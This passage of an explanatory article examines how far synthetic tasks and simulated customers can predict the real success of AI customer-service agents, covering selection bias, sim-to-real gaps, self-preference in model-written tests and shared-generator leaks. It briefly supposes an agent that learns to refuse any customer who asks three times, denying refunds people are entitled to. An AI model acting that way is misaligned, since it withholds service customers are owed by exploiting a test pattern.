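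Discarding the selection runs and testing the agent again corrects for this kind of luck. Ping and colleagues did this, and the exam scores in the table are averages over five new runs. Opus's failures on these tasks are therefore mostly repeatable.

The filter also selects tasks that are hard for Opus in particular, and fresh runs can't remove that effect. To measure it, developers need models that played no part in the selection. Ping and colleagues tested three, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, and report that their scores fell by 18 to 44 points. The exams are therefore hard for other models too. But GPT-5.2's score fell by less than Opus's in every domain. In the airline domain it fell by 18 points, while Opus's fell by 36.

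The exams are therefore not a fair way to compare Opus with other models. Opus beat GPT-5.2 by 6, 1 and 6 points on the original tasks but scored 12, 2 and 1 points below it on the exams. These margins are small for exams of this size, but all three shifted against Opus, which is the direction the filter would push them. A fairer exam would select tasks by the combined failures of several models and compare only models outside that group.

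The exams are also a small part of the tasks GRADUS generated. The difficulty rule was met by 39 percent of valid tasks in the airline domain, 24 percent in the car domain and 12 percent in retail. Opus's 60 percent on the retail exam therefore doesn't measure its success on generated retail tasks in general, let alone on real requests.

The reviewers also checked whether each reference was over-specified, meaning that a compliant agent could reasonably reach the same outcome with other steps or details. On average, they rated 11 percent of the airline references as materially over-specified and another 70 percent as partly over-specified. If the scorer enforces such details, an agent with an acceptable solution can fail. The car references were much less restrictive, and the reviewers rated 89 percent of the car requests as natural and none as contrived.

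### How well simulated customers predict real ones

Even with perfect weights, a predicted success rate will be wrong if simulated customers are easier or harder to serve than people. In the largest direct test of this, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people recruited to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable one.

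The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all their details at once, while people often left the agent to ask for them. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

The error can also go the other way. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, apparently because those models were bad at following the task's instructions. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more as people had, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

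They also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33 percent of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An airline therefore can't read a τ-bench score as a measure of customer satisfaction. These disagreements don't prove that the automatic reward was wrong so often, because a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids may call the conversation a success.

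The main results come from one agent, so they show that simulated success rates can be too high, but they don't show that simulators rank agents in the wrong order. The participants were also playing a role, and most were English speakers in the United States.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks also depended on which model played the customer, ranging from 67.0 to 75.9 percent across four models. For a comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five simulated runs succeeded, from none to all five.

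Over these levels, the agent's average success rate was 50 percent in simulation, by design, and 45.2 percent with participants in the United States. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks that the agent never solved in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people, and on tasks that it solved 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent. These errors might not cancel out for an airline whose customers mostly bring one kind of request.

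Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to the selection bias described above. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it has a 33 percent chance of failing all five runs, so a few tasks in the lowest group were likely not as hard as they looked. Selection bias doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew on the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. A test with a single simulated customer would not show this difference. The simulated results were also a worse guide for the second group.

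### Predicting the order and the direction of a change

Simulators have a better record at comparing versions of a system. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users with 909 human conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

The bank Nubank has used simulation to choose between versions of a customer-service agent. Alcobaça and colleagues compared four versions that the bank had already deployed, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. The same automated judge scored both sets. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, so it put five of the six pairs in the right order. With only four versions, a random ordering would do at least that well one time in six.

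The quality of the simulator made a clear difference. With a simpler one, built by prompting GPT-5.6 Sol directly, the best version ranked last. Realistic style seems to have mattered less. In 89 percent of the real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with only 22 percent of conversations from the better simulator.

Live tests on randomly assigned customers give further support. A new agent developed with the simulator raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 points. Nubank later chose one of 29 model configurations that had been tested in simulation, and it raised the share by another 8.8 points over the model it replaced. These tests show that simulation helped find good candidates, but they compared each chosen candidate only with the system it replaced, so they don't show whether a rejected candidate would have done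 better. Two employees of the company that makes the simulator co-wrote the paper.

Research on online shopping and marketing allows a more direct check, because companies have records of many past A/B tests, in which they randomly assigned customers to two versions of a product. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar and Perelli, 2026) simulated 40 such tests with users based on real behavioural data. The best configuration predicted the direction of the effect correctly 75 to 80 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, but always predicting an improvement would do better if most of the changes had worked.

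The size of an effect is harder to predict. *UserArena* (2026) used eight simulators to repeat a real comparison of two ways to rank products. All eight got the direction right, but their estimates ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real effect, and the closest was 0.71 times. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) found that an ordinary language model consistently exaggerated effects in 67 past marketing tests. Calibrating the model with real data from before each test reduced its squared error by a factor of about 77, not counting error due to noise in the real measurements.

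The airline could calibrate the agent's success rate in a similar way. Say the agent succeeds in 85 percent of 2,000 simulated tasks, and people then play the customer in 100 of them. In those 100, the agent succeeds 84 times with the simulator and 72 times with people. Subtracting the 12-point difference from 85 percent gives a corrected estimate of 73 percent.

The corrected estimate may be only slightly more precise than one based on the 100 human conversations alone. If 14 of the 100 tasks succeeded only with the simulator and two succeeded only with people, the standard errors are about 3.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. The simulated tasks add more precision when their results match the human results task by task. They are also useful for comparing many versions of an agent or finding rare failures, but a claim about the actual success rate still depends mainly on the human conversations.

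### Tests written by one of the competitors

A model that generates a test may also take it, or belong to the same family as a model that does. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts. The model that had written them judged the translations, and each model ranked itself first.

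To measure the bias, they took a model's average rank on its own test and subtracted its average rank on the other models' tests. A negative result means the model ranked higher on its own test. When each model wrote the test and judged the translations, the bias for translation into English ranged from −0.26 to −0.55 places in a ranking of three. When an independent program judged the translations, it ranged from −0.09 to −0.24. Writing the test seems to give a model a small advantage, and judging the translations too seems to increase it.

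Xu and colleagues trace part of the bias to repetitive writing. They had told the models to vary the topic, length and style, but each model's texts were still more like its own texts on other topics than like the other models' texts. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias, though not equally for all three models. The bias was also smaller in languages a model knew well. A test written by a strong model still gave reliable comparisons among much weaker models.

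The bias can also lower a model's score. *Silencer* (2025) measured it on several kinds of task and found that some models generally did worse on tests written by models. Developers therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from the score of the model that wrote the test.

These studies cover translation and other written answers, so the size of the effect for agents is unknown. A checker that reads a database leaves less room for biased judging. But the generator still chooses the situations and the customers' wording, and an agent built on the same model may find both easier to interpret. One result from Seshadri and colleagues suggests that sharing a model doesn't always help. The GPT-4o agent scored 67.8 percent when GPT-4o played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

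An airline choosing between agent suppliers can have models from three companies each write a third of the tasks, and report every agent's score on each set separately. If one agent leads on all three sets, its lead is unlikely to be explained by which model wrote the tasks. If it leads only on tasks written by a model from its own family, the airline needs to test the agents on human-written tasks before it decides.

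### Whether synthetic and human-made tests agree

Some synthetic tests rank models much as human-made ones do. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark built around library catalogues, ranked 24 models that turn text into vectors. On identifying a text's subject, its ranking was similar to those from two collections of natural text, though those two agreed more closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.958. Before extending the comparison to other forms of the task, the researchers fixed the level of correlation that would count as agreement, so they couldn't adjust the standard to suit the results.

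*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared models' accuracy on human-written questions with their accuracy on questions that language models generated from documents. The correlation was 0.743, so the generated questions are useful for separating strong models from weak ones but can still misrank models of similar ability.

Agreement between synthetic and human-made tests can also depend on what the developer is comparing. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) examined systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. Results from synthetic and human-made questions mostly agreed on the best search settings when the language model stayed the same, but were inconsistent in how they ranked different language models. The synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, and they may have favoured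 the style of GPT-4o, which wrote them. This suggests that the airline needs more caution in choosing between models than between two settings of the same agent.

Weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the synthetic test is at fault. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models score vulnerabilities and identify attackers. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models quite differently, with a Kendall's τ of 0.29 for vulnerabilities and 0.24 for attackers. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.29 means they agreed on only about 65 percent of pairs. The benchmarks differed in how they extracted and scored answers.

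A developer therefore needs to know how much agreement is possible. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this by drawing two random samples of the same size from one benchmark and comparing the rankings they produce. If the rankings from two samples of 50 human-written airline tasks agree at only τ = 0.6, a synthetic set of 50 tasks that agrees with them at 0.55 is close to the highest agreement possible. If the human samples agree at 0.9, the same 0.55 shows a real difference between the synthetic and human-written tasks.

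The correlation also depends on which agents are included. Almost any test will separate a very weak agent from a very strong one, so including both raises the correlation. The airline should calculate it using only the agents it might deploy.

### When one generator writes both the training and the test tasks

Developers usually guard against leaks by removing test tasks that closely resemble training tasks. This isn't enough when the same generator produced both sets, because tasks with no passenger, route or sentence in common can still share patterns typical of that generator.

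For example, a generator might write customers who ask three times when the policy forbids their request, but only twice when the policy allows it. An agent trained on these tasks can learn to refuse anyone who asks a third time, without checking the booking. It will pass new tasks from the same generator but wrongly refuse a real customer who is entitled to a refund and has to ask three times. Removing duplicates wouldn't help, because conversations can share this pattern and still differ in everything else. Xu and colleagues found that one model's texts on different topics were similar, which suggests that such patterns persist even when the model is prompted for variety.

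Mistakes shared by the training and test tasks are worse than shared habits. If the generator wrongly treats insurance as covering any reason for cancelling, both its training tasks and its test tasks will reward refunds for uncovered reasons. The agent's score will then rise as it learns to break the policy.

Using the same user simulator for training and testing causes a similar leak. If the simulated customers always volunteer their reservation number and insurance details, the agent gets no practice at asking for them, and the test can't reveal this.

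To estimate the effect of a shared generator, the developer can build two test sets, one from the training generator and one from an independent source, and run the agent on both before and after training. If the score rises by 30 points on the first set and 12 on the second, 18 points of the improvement didn't carry over to the independent set. Some of that gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the sets, so the developer should also test a control agent on both sets before and after training it on other data. If the control agent's two gains are about equal, the shared generator is the likelier explanation for the gap.

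The test is only partly independent if the same model writes it from a different prompt, or if a second model rewrites the first one's tasks. People who know the airline's policy should write at least some of the test. Ping and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this leak by testing their trained students on existing benchmarks instead of GRADUS exams.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a score on synthetic tasks only if they know how the developer produced the tasks and which ones it left out. For example, the counts that Ping and colleagues publish for their airline exam show that it represents 12 percent of the original candidates, and which steps removed the rest.

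The table lists what the airline's developer should report, with invented entries.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | The model and version that wrote the tasks, played the customers and judged the results, and whether it also supplied training tasks |
| Selection rule | Kept tasks that a different agent passed in two to six of eight runs; all published scores come from later runs |
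| Rejection rate | 600 candidates, 410 valid, 200 kept, with separate counts for refusals and permitted actions |
| Weights | 69 percent with equal weights and 90 percent with the shares in last year's records, with the rate for each situation |
| Repeated runs | Five runs of each task, with the variation between runs and between tasks |
| Agreement with an independent set | On 60 human-written tasks with people as customers, the best of four agents stayed first and the second and third changed places |

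The last item takes the most work, but it doesn't require repeating the whole test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare agents widely in simulation, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The report should state whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. Until the airline does this, it can use the synthetic score to find faults and choose which versions to try next, but it shouldn't quote the score as the success rate customers can expect.
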